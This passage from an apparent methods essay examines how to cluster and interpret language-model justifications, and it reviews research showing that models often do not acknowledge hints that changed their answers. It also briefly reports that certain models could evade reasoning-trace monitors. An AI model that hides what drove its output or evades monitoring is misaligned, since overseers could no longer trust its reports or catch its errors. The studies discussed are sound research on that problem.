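They discarded the noise, as well as clusters with fewer than 10 sentences or more than half of the sentences in their set. This removed 95% of the original 570,000 sentences. GPT-4o mini then filtered out clusters whose central sentence gave no reason, and GPT-4o shortened the remaining central sentences for display.

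Wright and colleagues ended up with 584 recurring justifications, which they call tropes, containing 20,597 sentences in total. Half of the tropes have 18 sentences or fewer, while the largest has 1,293. One trope, that society should recognise love regardless of gender, contains six sentences from Llama 2 and 59 from Llama 3, most of which repeat "love is love" or "love knows no gender" almost word for word.

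Most of the tropes appeared in the answers of at least two models, and models from the same family tended to share more of them. The researchers also compared political personas on the 18 statements about social values, treating mainstream left and mainstream right as one group. Thirty-two tropes appeared under every political orientation, including the claim that marijuana is less harmful than some legal substances. When the same models had to choose from fixed options, their stances differed greatly between political personas. The researchers concluded that comparing only stances can miss similarities in the arguments behind them.

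The paper reports two automated checks on the clusters. In one, a model classified 92% of the sentences as favouring their cluster's trope and 6.4% as opposing it. In the other, a model trained to compare sentences found that 47.1% implied the shortened trope, 52.3% were neutral and 0.6% contradicted it. The paper combines the first two figures into 99.4%, which is less reassuring than it sounds because a sentence on an unrelated subject would also be neutral. Some clusters also have labels that make little sense alone. One cluster that appeared in all six models has the central sentence "This, in turn, leads to more personal freedom and autonomy", and readers can't tell what "this" refers to without the sentence before it. Another central sentence opens with "As a Brazilian", a kind of persona phrase that researchers should remove before clustering.

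### What splitting by stance hides

Wright and colleagues separated the replies by stance because they thought a model was unlikely to use the same reason both for and against a statement. This is plausible for a specific reason like "marijuana is less harmful than alcohol", but less so for a broad consideration such as cost. In the invented congestion-charge example, the model could write "She drives to work, so the fee would be expensive" for one resident and "She takes the bus, so the fee would cost her nothing" for another. Both sentences are about cost, but clustering supporters and opponents separately puts the sentences in different clusters, and the researcher may conclude that only opponents care about cost.

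The split also limits what the 32 shared tropes can show. Each trope comes from replies on one side of one statement, so a trope shared by far-left and far-right personas shows that both sometimes took the same side for the same reason. It can't show that they used the same reason for opposite sides. Wright and colleagues describe similar justifications alongside "disparate stances", but stances differed most clearly in the fixed-option replies, and the tropes came from the open ones. The two formats often produced different stances even for the same persona. For Llama 3, the gap between formats was wider with a far-right persona than with none. Some of the shared arguments may therefore come from personas that disagreed when they had to pick an option but agreed when they could write freely.

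The stance labels are also wrong 13% of the time, and when a supporting reply is mislabelled as opposing, its reasons are grouped with the opposing ones. With thousands of replies, ten similar mistakes are enough to create a cluster on the wrong side.

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by clustering the justifications twice, once within each stance and once all together, with the stance recorded for each sentence. In the congestion-charge data, clustering them all together could put sentences about cost from both sides in one cluster, and clustering within each stance would show what each side says about cost.

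### What happens to the discarded sentences

Discarding 95% of sentences may be reasonable, because replies to political questions contain many sentences that give no reason, such as those that announce an opinion, introduce a topic or thank the interviewer. But DBSCAN discards sentences that have too few close neighbours, whether or not they contain a reason. It can therefore drop a common reason that models express in many different ways and keep a less common one that a model always phrases the same way.

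The 20,597 remaining sentences are 3.6% of the original 570,000. Since each belongs to one reply, at most about 29% of the 70,000 replies can contain at least one of the 584 tropes. The tropes are therefore good evidence that models repeat certain arguments across prompts, but not of the full range of reasons the models gave or the share of replies that gave each one.

The simplest way to find out what is missing is to read a random sample of the discarded sentences, a check the paper doesn't report. If 60 out of 200 sampled sentences contained a relevant reason, that would suggest about 162,000 discarded sentences with reasons, roughly eight times as many as the clusters contain. If only two did, the filter would have worked well.

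Discarding rare sentences may lose less information with model-written text than with human text, because models repeat themselves more. Kim and colleagues compared essays that argued for the same main claim in newspaper debates. In the human essays, 41.0% of the supporting arguments had no close match in another essay in the group, compared with 9.1% in essays that five current models wrote from the debate question alone. But the few unusual reasons in model-written justifications may be the ones that refer to specific details of a persona, so a researcher studying personas has a reason to keep them.

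### Having a language model write and apply the list

Embeddings capture how similar two texts are overall, and this may depend more on subject and phrasing than on the reason given. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) compared BERTopic's groups with human labels for app reviews, using 12 categories. The paper measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

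κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. For example, if two coders each mark 20% of a set of justifications as mentioning air quality, they would agree on 68% of the set by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69.

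Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.544 between two people and only 0.241 between BERTopic and the human labels. BERTopic did fairly well with concrete subjects, such as problems with Chinese or English, but matched none of the human labels for trust or privacy. It tended to put those reviews into larger groups such as general praise. Reasons for political stances are often abstract too, so clustering may well miss a reason like fairness when models express it in different ways.

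A language model can apply a definition of fairness to each justification regardless of its wording. It can also give one justification several labels, whereas the clustering algorithms above put each text in one cluster at most. In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis*, Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues (2026) used four prompts to analyse 903 answers from a survey of European PhD students. GPT-5.4 read the answers, proposed categories with short descriptions, and assigned each answer to one or more categories. It then proposed broader themes and assigned each category to one theme.

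For *In your own words*, Wang, Saperstein and Pierson (2026) asked 1,004 Americans to describe their race, gender and sexual orientation, then used embeddings and a language model to find themes in the answers. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, turned each answer's embedding into a list of numbers, mostly zeros, in which each nonzero number tended to represent one recurring idea. A language model named each idea from the answers that scored highest on it, then read every answer and marked whether the idea was present. For 24 of the themes, the researchers compared the model's marks with human marks on 100 answers per theme. The median kappa was 0.65, with higher agreement on race (0.77) than on gender (0.54).

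Wang and colleagues also looked for ideas the method had missed. They read 100 answers on each subject and found that the missing ideas typically occurred in 1–10% of the answers. For instance, discrimination came up in 5% of the answers about race but had no theme of its own. Doubling the number of themes from 32 to 64 recovered many of the missing ideas but produced more duplicates. BERTopic left a substantial share of the same answers out of the analysis.

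Researchers can also write the list of reasons themselves. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues studied how models justified their choices of whom a self-driving car should save. They read about 100 replies, drew up a list of 16 reasons and had Gemini 2.5 Flash use it to label the justifications. Half the reasons were about consequences, such as saving the most lives, and half about duties or principles, such as treating everyone equally. Gemini's labels had an F1 score of 0.82 when measured against human labels.

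A fixed list of reasons makes it easy to compare prompts. Samway and colleagues subtracted the share of duty-based reasons from the share of consequence-based ones. Models appealed more to consequences when they gave their decision first, with an average difference of 0.23, compared with 0.05 when they gave their reasons first. However, the researchers checked Gemini's labels only on reason-first replies from two models. If Gemini made different mistakes on decision-first replies, some of the gap could come from the labelling.

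Letting a model write the list of reasons is riskier than letting it apply one. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) first tried to build the list with language models, but then adapted an existing one by hand. With that list, kappa was 0.55 between a person and the model, slightly higher than the 0.49 between two people. But the model assigned labels more freely than the human coder, which inflated the counts. A researcher who reports that 60% of justifications mention fairness should therefore check how many of those labels a person would accept.

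Recent models do apply detailed lists about as consistently as people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with a set of original human coders at about 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. The human coders agreed with each other at 0.45. Weaker models did not always reach the human level. Both figures are modest, so the list itself may be hard to apply. According to research summarised in *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), agreement is generally high with a few categories but varies widely with 10 to 30.

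Kim and colleagues had a model compare pairs of arguments from the same debate, without using a list. It rated each pair's overlap on a four-point scale from equivalent to different. When they reduced the scale to substantial overlap or none, the model agreed with each of two human coders on 93 of 100 pairs. Comparing pairs works well for small sets of arguments, but the number of pairs grows quickly. The 180 invented justifications for opposition would need 16,110 comparisons, and Wright and colleagues' 20,597 sentences would need about 212 million.

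For a few thousand justifications, having a model label them from a list of reasons now seems better than clustering, if the researcher edits the list and checks the labels. Clustering is still useful for finding repeated reasons missing from the list, and it is much cheaper for very large collections.

### Testing whether the clusters are stable

A small change in the settings can produce different clusters, and Wright and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to its settings and inputs. A researcher can test for this by repeating the analysis with a slightly different radius, another embedding model or a random 80% of the justifications, and comparing the results. If a model wrote the list of reasons, the researcher can have it propose and apply a new list, then compare the results in the same way.

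Cluster names and numbers may change between runs, so the comparison has to use pairs of justifications. Take these six invented justifications for opposing the congestion charge:

1. The fee would eat into her wages.
2. He can't afford another monthly bill.
3. Low-paid drivers would feel the charge most.
4. Rich drivers could pay and carry on as before.
5. It is unfair to people with no bus route.
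6. People in the suburbs would pay for cleaner streets elsewhere.

The first run produces the clusters {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, which the researcher might call cost and fairness. The second run produces {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Only the third justification changes clusters, and it could reasonably belong to either.

Six justifications form 15 pairs. Four pairs are together in both runs (1–2, 4–5, 4–6 and 5–6), and six are apart in both. The other five are together in one run and apart in the other. The *Rand index* is the share of pairs that both runs treat the same way:

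Rand index = (a + d) / N = (4 + 6) / 15 = 0.67,

where a is the number of pairs together in both runs, d is the number apart in both, and N is the total number of pairs.

This figure looks better than it should because random groupings would also agree on many pairs. The *adjusted Rand index* corrects for this in the same way as kappa. Let p be the number of pairs together in the first run and q the number together in the second. In the example, p = 3 + 3 = 6 and q = 1 + 6 = 7. If we shuffled the justifications at random but kept the cluster sizes, the expected number of pairs together in both runs would be e = pq / N = 42 / 15 = 2.8. The formula takes the average of p and q, m = (6 + 7) / 2 = 6.5, as the maximum. Then

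adjusted Rand index = (a − e) / (m − e) = (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32.

A value of 1 means the groupings are identical, 0 is the value expected by chance, and negative values are possible. One borderline justification lowers the index a lot here because there are only six. Among 180, it would make almost no difference, so a value of 0.32 would suggest that many justifications had changed groups.

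The index depends on how the researcher treats noise, meaning the sentences a run leaves unclustered. If these count as one big cluster and both runs discard 95% of the data, the index will mostly measure whether the runs discarded the same sentences. If the researcher leaves out every sentence that either run discarded, the index ignores sentences that moved in or out of a cluster. It is best to calculate the index both ways and report how many sentences each run clustered.

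The adjusted Rand index can also compare a model's groups with a person's. Bergmann and colleagues found an average of 0.61 for GPT-5.4's categories and 0.54 for its broader themes. For the categories, it ranged from 0.35 on a question about improving students' finances to 0.85 on a question that invited any other comments. They describe these averages as close to the human coders' own consistency of 0.68, but that figure compares each person's categories with the same person's themes. Only one person coded each question, so the study can't show how well two people would have agreed.

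### Checking the clusters against human judgement

A grouping can be perfectly stable and still be wrong, for example if an algorithm always groups sentences that begin the same way. Models can also agree on a wrong label, because they may have learned the same mistaken associations. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), three models from different companies gave identical labels to 58.9% of 756 survey answers, and the paper warns that this measures reliability rather than validity.

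People therefore need to read some of the justifications, and it matters which ones they read. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), two people and a model labelled 200 answers, 100 drawn at random and 100 selected using the model's own labels. The paper reports agreement on the random answers separately, because choosing cases by the model's label can inflate agreement with the model. Similarly, a researcher who reads only sentences from the clusters will never find reasons the clustering missed.

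It also helps if the readers don't know the cluster's name, since a label like "cost" makes it easy to see cost in a vague sentence. In *ProxAnn* (2025), people saw example documents from a cluster, described the category in their own words and rated how well other documents fitted it. The clusters they disagreed on most tended to be broad or mix several themes. For the invented residents, the researcher could show readers five justifications from the supposed cost cluster, then ask them to pick out the rest from a mix that includes justifications from other clusters and the discarded set. If the readers can't agree, the researcher should split or redefine the cluster before counting it.

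## Reading the clusters without mistaking frequency for influence

Suppose the researcher in the invented congestion-charge example has labelled all 400 justifications by reason and checked the labels by hand. Cost appears in 126 of the 180 justifications for opposition and in 22 of the 220 for support. These counts don't show that cost drives the model's predictions of opposition, but they have two more modest uses.

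The counts describe what the model writes. For these residents and this prompt, cost appears in 70% of the model's justifications for opposition and 10% of those for support. Another prompt, model or list of reasons could change both figures, so the researcher should report these choices along with the counts. Some uses of the data require only a description of what the model writes. For example, *Too Open for Opinion?* suggests using model-written answers to identify the important terms in a debate and compare perspectives on it.

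The counts also point to possible influences on the predictions. Cost may be one, so it is worth testing by editing the descriptions. But the counts cover only reasons that the model put into words, so the researcher should also test any other detail of the descriptions that might matter, including party, which no justification mentions.

### Common reasons and reasons that separate the stances

A common reason can appear equally often on both sides, and a rare one can appear almost entirely on one side. The table below shows cost and two more invented reasons.

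| Reason (invented data) | Opposition (180) | Support (220) | All (400) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 90 (50%) | 110 (50%) | 200 (50%) | 1 |
| Cost | 126 (70%) | 22 (10%) | 148 (37%) | 21 |
| No bus route nearby | 9 (5%) | 1 (0.5%) | 10 (2.5%) | 11.5 |

The *odds* of citing a reason are the number of justifications that cite it divided by the number that don't. The *odds ratio* compares these odds between the two stances. For cost, it is

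(126 / 54) / (22 / 198) = 21.

An odds ratio of 1 means that the reason is equally common on both sides. If 70% of justifications for opposition cite cost, compared with 10% on the other side, the odds ratio is 21, but justifications for opposition are only seven times as likely to cite it.

Fairness is the most common reason in the table, but whether a justification mentions it doesn't help us guess the stance. Mentioning a missing bus route is a strong sign of opposition, but it comes up so rarely that the estimate is very uncertain. If all 400 justifications were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.4 to 92, compared with 12 to 36 for cost. Model-written justifications are often near copies of each other, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

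Clusters that only restate the stance would have very high odds ratios, which is another reason to remove them before counting. In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) coded shoppers' reasons for wanting or rejecting a product. They left labels such as general liking out of their main analysis because these can reveal the outcome.

An odds ratio of 1 also doesn't show that a reason had no influence. The model may have predicted opposition for some residents because the charge seemed unfair to them, and support for others because it seemed fair that drivers should pay. Fairness would then have influenced the predictions for both groups. Recording whether each mention counts for or against the charge, as Pandey and Jajoo did with their shoppers' reasons, would reveal this pattern. A consideration that appears in every justification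 can't separate the stances, even if every prediction depends on it.

### Splitting the counts by party

The model predicts opposition for far more Republicans than Democrats, so the researcher also checks whether party affects how often the model cites cost.

| Invented data | Cite cost | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans, opposition | 98 | 140 | 70% |
| Democrats, opposition | 28 | 40 | 70% |
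| Republicans, support | 6 | 60 | 10% |
| Democrats, support | 16 | 160 | 10% |

Among people with the same predicted stance, the model cites cost at the same rate for Republicans and Democrats. It cites cost for more Republicans overall (104 of 200, against 44 of 200 Democrats) only because it predicts opposition for more of them.

Party makes a large difference to the predicted stance even among residents whose justifications are alike in whether they cite cost. When the justification cites cost, the model predicts opposition for 98 of 104 Republicans (94%) and 28 of 44 Democrats (64%). When it doesn't, the model predicts opposition for 42 of 96 Republicans (44%) and 12 of 156 Democrats (8%). Differences in how often the model cites cost therefore can't explain the whole gap between the parties. Party, or some detail that goes with it in the descriptions, must also matter in a way that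 the mentions of cost don't capture.

### Three explanations for the same counts

At least three processes could have produced these counts.

*The reason produced the answer.* The model processes each resident's situation, and cost becomes a prominent factor for 104 Republicans and 44 Democrats. It then predicts opposition for 94% of those Republicans and 64% of those Democrats, compared with 44% of the other Republicans and 8% of the other Democrats. The justifications accurately reflect that cost was a factor.

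*The answer produced the reason.* The model predicts opposition for 140 Republicans and 40 Democrats, perhaps because of the party label. It then writes a reason to fit each prediction, mentioning cost in 70% of its reasons for opposition and 10% of its reasons for support.

*Something else produced both.* The party label or another detail leads the model to represent the charge unfavourably for the same 140 Republicans and 40 Democrats. That representation determines the stance and separately makes the model mention cost 70% of the time. The stance and the mention of cost don't affect each other.

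All three processes yield exactly the same table. The first two do so because we can break down the probability of a stance s and a mention of cost c, for a resident of party r, in either order:

P(c | r) × P(s | c, r) = P(s | r) × P(c | s, r).

We can't determine which process took place from the counts alone. For example, we calculated the odds ratio by comparing how often the two stances come with a mention of cost. If we instead compare the stances of residents whose justifications do and don't cite cost, we get (126 / 22) / (54 / 198), which is also 21.

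The identical rates for the two parties are consistent with both explanations. The second could produce them because a model that writes reasons to fit an answer may not use the party label at that point, but an unfavourable picture that determines the stance would lead to the same rates. Real data would also be noisier. If 28 of 40 Democratic opponents cite cost, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%.

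The order of the reply helps only a little in telling the three explanations apart. If the stance comes before the reason, the written sentence about cost can't have caused the stance, but the consideration of cost still could have. All three explanations remain possible if the reason comes first. Different explanations may also be right for different residents.

Research on personas makes it quite plausible that a few details could produce both the stance and the reason. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) used 14,000 personas built from real people's answers to a survey of 28 European countries. Two models, given these personas, answered 15 attitude questions that the same people had answered. On a scale where the total variance of the human answers is 1, the persona accounted for 0.617 of variance in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and 0.468 in GPT-5-mini's,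 but only 0.192 in the people's own answers. The detail closest in meaning to the question tended to have the most influence. When the researchers withheld the most influential detail, the second most influential one became the strongest on 13 of the 15 questions.

They didn't study justifications, but a detail that largely determines the stance could easily shape the justification too. If a persona includes concern for the environment, the model may predict support for a climate policy and accurately cite that concern as the reason. If the influential detail is a party label, the model will probably cite something else.

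### From seven clusters to an "average" profile

In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) used clusters of explanations to investigate how models choose their answers. They had 22 models complete 11 psychological questionnaires in Russian, on subjects such as personality, anxiety and aggression. After each questionnaire, they showed the model its answers and asked it to explain them. They collected 1,976 explanations, removed some boilerplate, and clustered the embeddings with HDBSCAN.

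The algorithm found seven clusters. Typical phrases included "modeling subjective states", "internal consistency of answers" and "lack of personal experience". An expert with a psychology background looked for patterns in each cluster. The researchers concluded that models tend to build an "average" psychological profile from patterns in their training data.

The clusters don't fully support this conclusion, partly because the models were prompted for much of what they wrote. They were instructed to describe how they modelled subjective states or emotions, and to specify which limitations of a language model had influenced the answers. We should therefore expect many explanations to discuss subjective states and the lack of personal experience, whatever determined the answers. The original questionnaire prompt also included an instruction to answer as a human and imagine typical situations,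 so an explanation that refers to a typical person may only be repeating that instruction.

The method also favours very general explanations. Each explanation covered a whole questionnaire, so a reason for one answer could easily get lost. The researchers set the minimum cluster size at 150, so a reason found in 5% of the explanations (about 99) was too rare to form its own cluster.

The questionnaire scores also fit the conclusion poorly. According to the paper, the explanations describe an emotionally balanced person, but almost all the models scored high on neuroticism, and most had elevated scores for hostility. If the average person in the training data is neurotic and hostile, then the explanations are wrong to describe a balanced one. The models also differed. For instance, 17 had a secure attachment style, while three had a fearful-avoidant one. It seems unlikely that they were all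 constructing the same average person, although each may have learned a different average.

The clusters do support the narrower claim that, when asked to explain their answers to these questionnaires, the models often describe simulating a balanced and consistent person. Fedorinina and colleagues note that the explanations may not accurately reflect how the models chose their answers, and they do not claim a direct causal link between the explanations and the models' internal computation. This caveat also applies to the "average" profile.

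### Why tight clusters are not evidence of faithfulness

The seven clusters had an average cohesion of 0.91, which the paper cites as a sign of high clustering quality. Cohesion measures how similar the texts in a cluster are to each other, so a high score isn't evidence that the texts are faithful. Faithfulness depends on how the texts relate to the process that produced the answers.

In the invented example, the model could write the same sentence, "The fee would be too expensive", in all 126 justifications for opposition that cite cost. The cluster would be perfectly cohesive whether cost had determined every prediction or none of them. Faithful justifications might well form looser clusters, since different details could matter to different residents.

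Model-written answers also tend to resemble one another. In the drone survey from *A Penny for Your Prompts*, the average cosine similarity between answers was 0.535 for model-written text and 0.347 for human text. These figures aren't comparable with 0.91, because the studies used different texts and methods, but they suggest that we should expect fairly tight clusters whenever a model answers the same prompt many times.

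High cohesion does not show that the clusters are distinct. If all 1,976 explanations were very similar, almost any way of dividing them would produce cohesive groups. A researcher also needs to know how similar texts in different clusters are, which the silhouette score takes into account.

### Similar justifications for different changes

Models can also give similar justifications while their outputs change in different ways. In *Analysing LLM Persona Generation and Fairness Interpretation in Polarised Geopolitical Contexts*, Aizaz and Nguyen (2026) had five models each write 640 descriptions of Palestinian and Israeli people by filling in a template, choosing details such as gender, job and social class. Some prompts mentioned the war in Gaza. They also tested an instruction to avoid harmful assumptions or stereotypes. Both with and without this instruction, they asked the models afterwards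 to explain their choices.

With the added instruction, all five models used more words related to bias and fairness in their justifications, with average increases from 10.66% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 22.66% for GPT-4.1. The descriptions changed less uniformly. The share of men in GPT-4.1's descriptions fell from 76% to 45%, and most of the difference went to women, while Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B replaced most of their men with women and non-binary people. Some models described many more people as students. In the war context, however, Gemini still described some Palestinians as water carriers and Qwen still described some as scavengers, while Israelis remained graphic designers and technology executives.

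A researcher who clustered these justifications would probably find a large group about fairness shared by all five models. The researcher would learn little from that group about how the instruction had changed each model's descriptions, or about the many differences that remained between the descriptions of Palestinians and Israelis.

The justifications may still have been faithful. The instruction did change the descriptions, so a concern for fairness may have influenced every model, with each interpreting fairness differently. But the instruction was still in the context when the models wrote their justifications, so they may have been repeating it. Words that were not in the instruction, such as "neutral" and "diversity", also became more common, although the models could have been elaborating on the instruction. Aizaz and Nguyen found a similar shift in the reasoning that Qwen and Gemini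 produced before the descriptions, which suggests that the models did not bring up fairness only when justifying what they had written.

A single explanation can leave out how often the model makes the same choice. In one of the printed justifications, Gemma 3 27B explained that it had chosen "she" for an Israeli child because the word was "a neutral and common starting point". A reader of that justification would not guess that, without the added instruction, the model made about 96% of the people female.

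### Comparing the model's reasons with people's reasons

A separate question is whether models give the same reasons as real people. Researchers can study this without knowing what drove the model's predictions.

Pandey and Jajoo had 94 Indian women rate how likely they were to buy each of three sunscreens and then explain why. They used language models to code the explanations into seven kinds of reason, such as price and trust in the evidence. Each kind could count for or against buying. A model then received a description of each woman, her sunscreen habits and the product information, and predicted her reasons without seeing her rating or explanation.

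On 30 difficult cases, the model identified 62.5% of the kinds of reason the women had given, but it listed so many others that only 21% of its predictions were right. It often repeated the product's selling points. In the paper's example, a woman doubts that plant-based ingredients will protect her skin, while the model lists natural ingredients as a reason in the product's favour.

The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict the women's ratings from their descriptions, the product information and the women's own reasons. They then gave it different sets of reasons for the 30 difficult cases and measured its average error on the five-point scale.

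| Reasons supplied | Average error |
|---|---|
| The women's own reasons | 1.278 |
| No reasons | 1.760 |
| The women's reasons, shuffled between cases | 1.853 |
| Reasons predicted by the language model | 2.276 |

Shuffling the reasons keeps each one as common as before but matches it with the wrong woman or product. Predictions made with the shuffled reasons were slightly worse than those made with none. A model could therefore reproduce the frequency of every human reason and still be useless for working out who holds which one. Predictions made with the language model's own predicted reasons were even worse than those made with the shuffled ones.

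This was a small study of one kind of product by two authors at a start-up, who chose the 30 cases for their difficulty. The women also gave their reasons after their ratings, so some of those reasons may be post-hoc too. Pandey and Jajoo therefore do not claim that the reasons caused the ratings.

Models do better when they know more about a person's views. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) drew on interviews with 54 people about healthcare, surveillance and zoning. Models read some of each person's answers and predicted how that person thought a particular factor affected support for a policy, such as whether more reliable technology would increase support for surveillance cameras. GPT-4o was right 74.7% of the time, and the best system 77.6%. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 65.8% of the time. When some participants repeated the exercise two weeks later,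 their answers matched their earlier ones 84.8% of the time.

When GPT-4o was given only demographic information, its accuracy fell to 58.5%, which is worse than always guessing the most common answer. This is a bad sign for studies like the invented one, where the descriptions contain little beyond party, age, income and commute. Li and colleagues also warn that people may simplify or rationalise their own reasons, so even a perfect match would not show that the model had recovered how a person thinks.

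A model can also predict a choice correctly and still give poor reasons for it. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) used 12 real studies in which a total of 3,431 people chose where to click on images such as website and app screenshots. GPT-4.1 picked the most popular place to click in 71% of the tasks. But its answers to follow-up questions, many of which asked for the reasons behind a choice, were less varied than the human ones and mostly generic. For example, GPT-4.1 would call a page comprehensive because the page had several navigation options, while people described past experiences, things they had overlooked and options they had considered but not clicked. Kuric and colleagues are affiliated with a user-research company, so they may have a commercial interest in the comparison.

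All three studies test whether a model's justifications match the reasons real people have, or at least the reasons they report. They don't test whether the justifications describe what caused the model's output. A model that repeats a sunscreen's selling points may be wrong about the customer's reasons, but those selling points may still be what led it to predict a purchase.

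## Ways the stated reasons depart from the real ones

Unlike counts of reasons, some experiments can show whether justifications are faithful, because the researchers know what influenced the answer. These experiments have found several kinds of error, and a single collection of justifications may contain all of them.

### Four kinds of failure

Suppose one of the invented residents is a Republican nurse who works in the city centre, drives there and earns a modest salary. The model predicts that she opposes the congestion charge. The reasons it gives for that prediction could differ from the real ones in four ways.

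*The stated reasons omit a factor that affected the prediction.* The only stated reason is the cost of the fee, but the model would have predicted support if the description had called the woman a Democrat.

*It cites something that had no effect.* The model mentions her modest salary, but it would have predicted opposition whatever she earned.

*It misstates how much each reason mattered.* The model writes that her commute mattered most and her party only slightly, but changing the commute would lower the probability of opposition by 5 percentage points, and changing the party by 40.

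*The model gives a reason that it would also give for the opposite answer.* For example, it writes that a woman opposes a congestion charge because she works in the city centre and would have to pay. If it had predicted support, it would have written that she works in the centre and would enjoy the cleaner air.

These failures can overlap. They are failures only if we read the justification as an account of the prediction rather than of the nurse's own reasons. Every short justification leaves something out, so an omission matters more when the missing factor had a large effect on the prediction.

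### Hints that change the answer

Much of the research on omissions builds on *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added misleading features to prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. For example, some prompts attributed an answer to an expert, and others contained worked examples in which the position of the answer followed a pattern. These features changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their written reasoning.

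*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models' reasoning traces acknowledge what influenced their answers. According to Young, the study put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where the hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. Traces that left the hint out tended to be longer, so a long trace may still be incomplete.

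Young repeated the experiment in 2026 with 12 models that anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1 and several newer ones. The models answered 498 academic questions, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, and another to the model itself in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. This happened 10,276 times for the five kinds of hint that added text to the prompt.

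Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each trace acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. It found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. Young tested an older and a newer model from both DeepSeek and Qwen, and in both pairs the newer model acknowledged the hint more often.

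Mentions of the hints were much more common in the traces than in the replies to the user. Young measured this gap by searching for keywords such as "professor", which is a cruder method than the judge because it counts any mention.

| Model | Traces that mention the hint | Replies that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
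| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| Average of all 12 | 87.5% | 28.6% |

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) breaks down 10,506 similar cases. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in the trace but not in the reply, and in 0.5% it mentioned the hint in the reply but not in the trace. The overall rates are so close to Young's that the two papers may well use the same data, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

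Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that nobody asked the models what had influenced them. They were told to select an answer, and a reply that does little more than that won't include an acknowledgement. The gap still matters to anyone who collects only replies, but it doesn't show what the models would have written if asked for their reasons.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers inserted reasoning into models' traces, which reliably changed the outputs, and then asked the models about it. Most models rarely acknowledged the influence. Qwen3-235B did so about 71% of the time when the inserted reasoning was plausible, but only 17.9% of the time when it was extreme.

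### What the acknowledgement rates can tell us

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. For the professor hint, Claude Sonnet 4 found one in 53.9% of the influenced cases, while a method that began with a keyword search found one in 97.3%. A trace can mention the professor, contain reasoning that treats the professor's opinion as irrelevant, and still end with the professor's answer. The keyword method counts this as an acknowledgement, although nothing in the trace attributes the answer to the professor's opinion.

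Differences in method may also explain why Young reported 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while Chen and colleagues reported 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge may have used a broader definition, and the model may have changed since the earlier study. We therefore can't rank models by comparing percentages from different papers.

Some of the traces that left out the hint may also have been faithful. Each model answered each question only once without a hint, and almost any change to a prompt can change an answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer by chance, the hint had not influenced it, but Young's method would still count the trace as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint.

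A trace can also be faithful without mentioning the hint, according to the subtitle of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). For example, a hint could lead the model to consider an answer it would have ignored, and the model could then find arguments that determine its choice. The trace would be incomplete, but the reasons in it would be real. Similarly, the nurse's party could make the model pay more attention to the cost of the fee. A justification that cited only cost would then omit the party but correctly identify cost as a reason.

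The evidence is more limited for the newest models. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra models could evade the systems that monitor their reasoning traces, a finding based largely on adversarial tests.

### Contradictory answers without hints

The hint experiments use prompts that few researchers would write in ordinary work. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning in plain factual questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one correct answer is yes and the other is no. Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step each time.

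In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 replies. In the one printed in the paper, it correctly reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked instead whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model still answered no in 126 of 200 replies. In the printed reply to that question, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. A reader who saw only one of these replies might find its argument convincing.

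A pair of questions was flagged if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions, its answers to similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points, and the correct answer to the question it did worse on went against that lean. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget had two flagged pairs (0.04%). These models are no longer current, and the strict conditions would miss milder inconsistencies.

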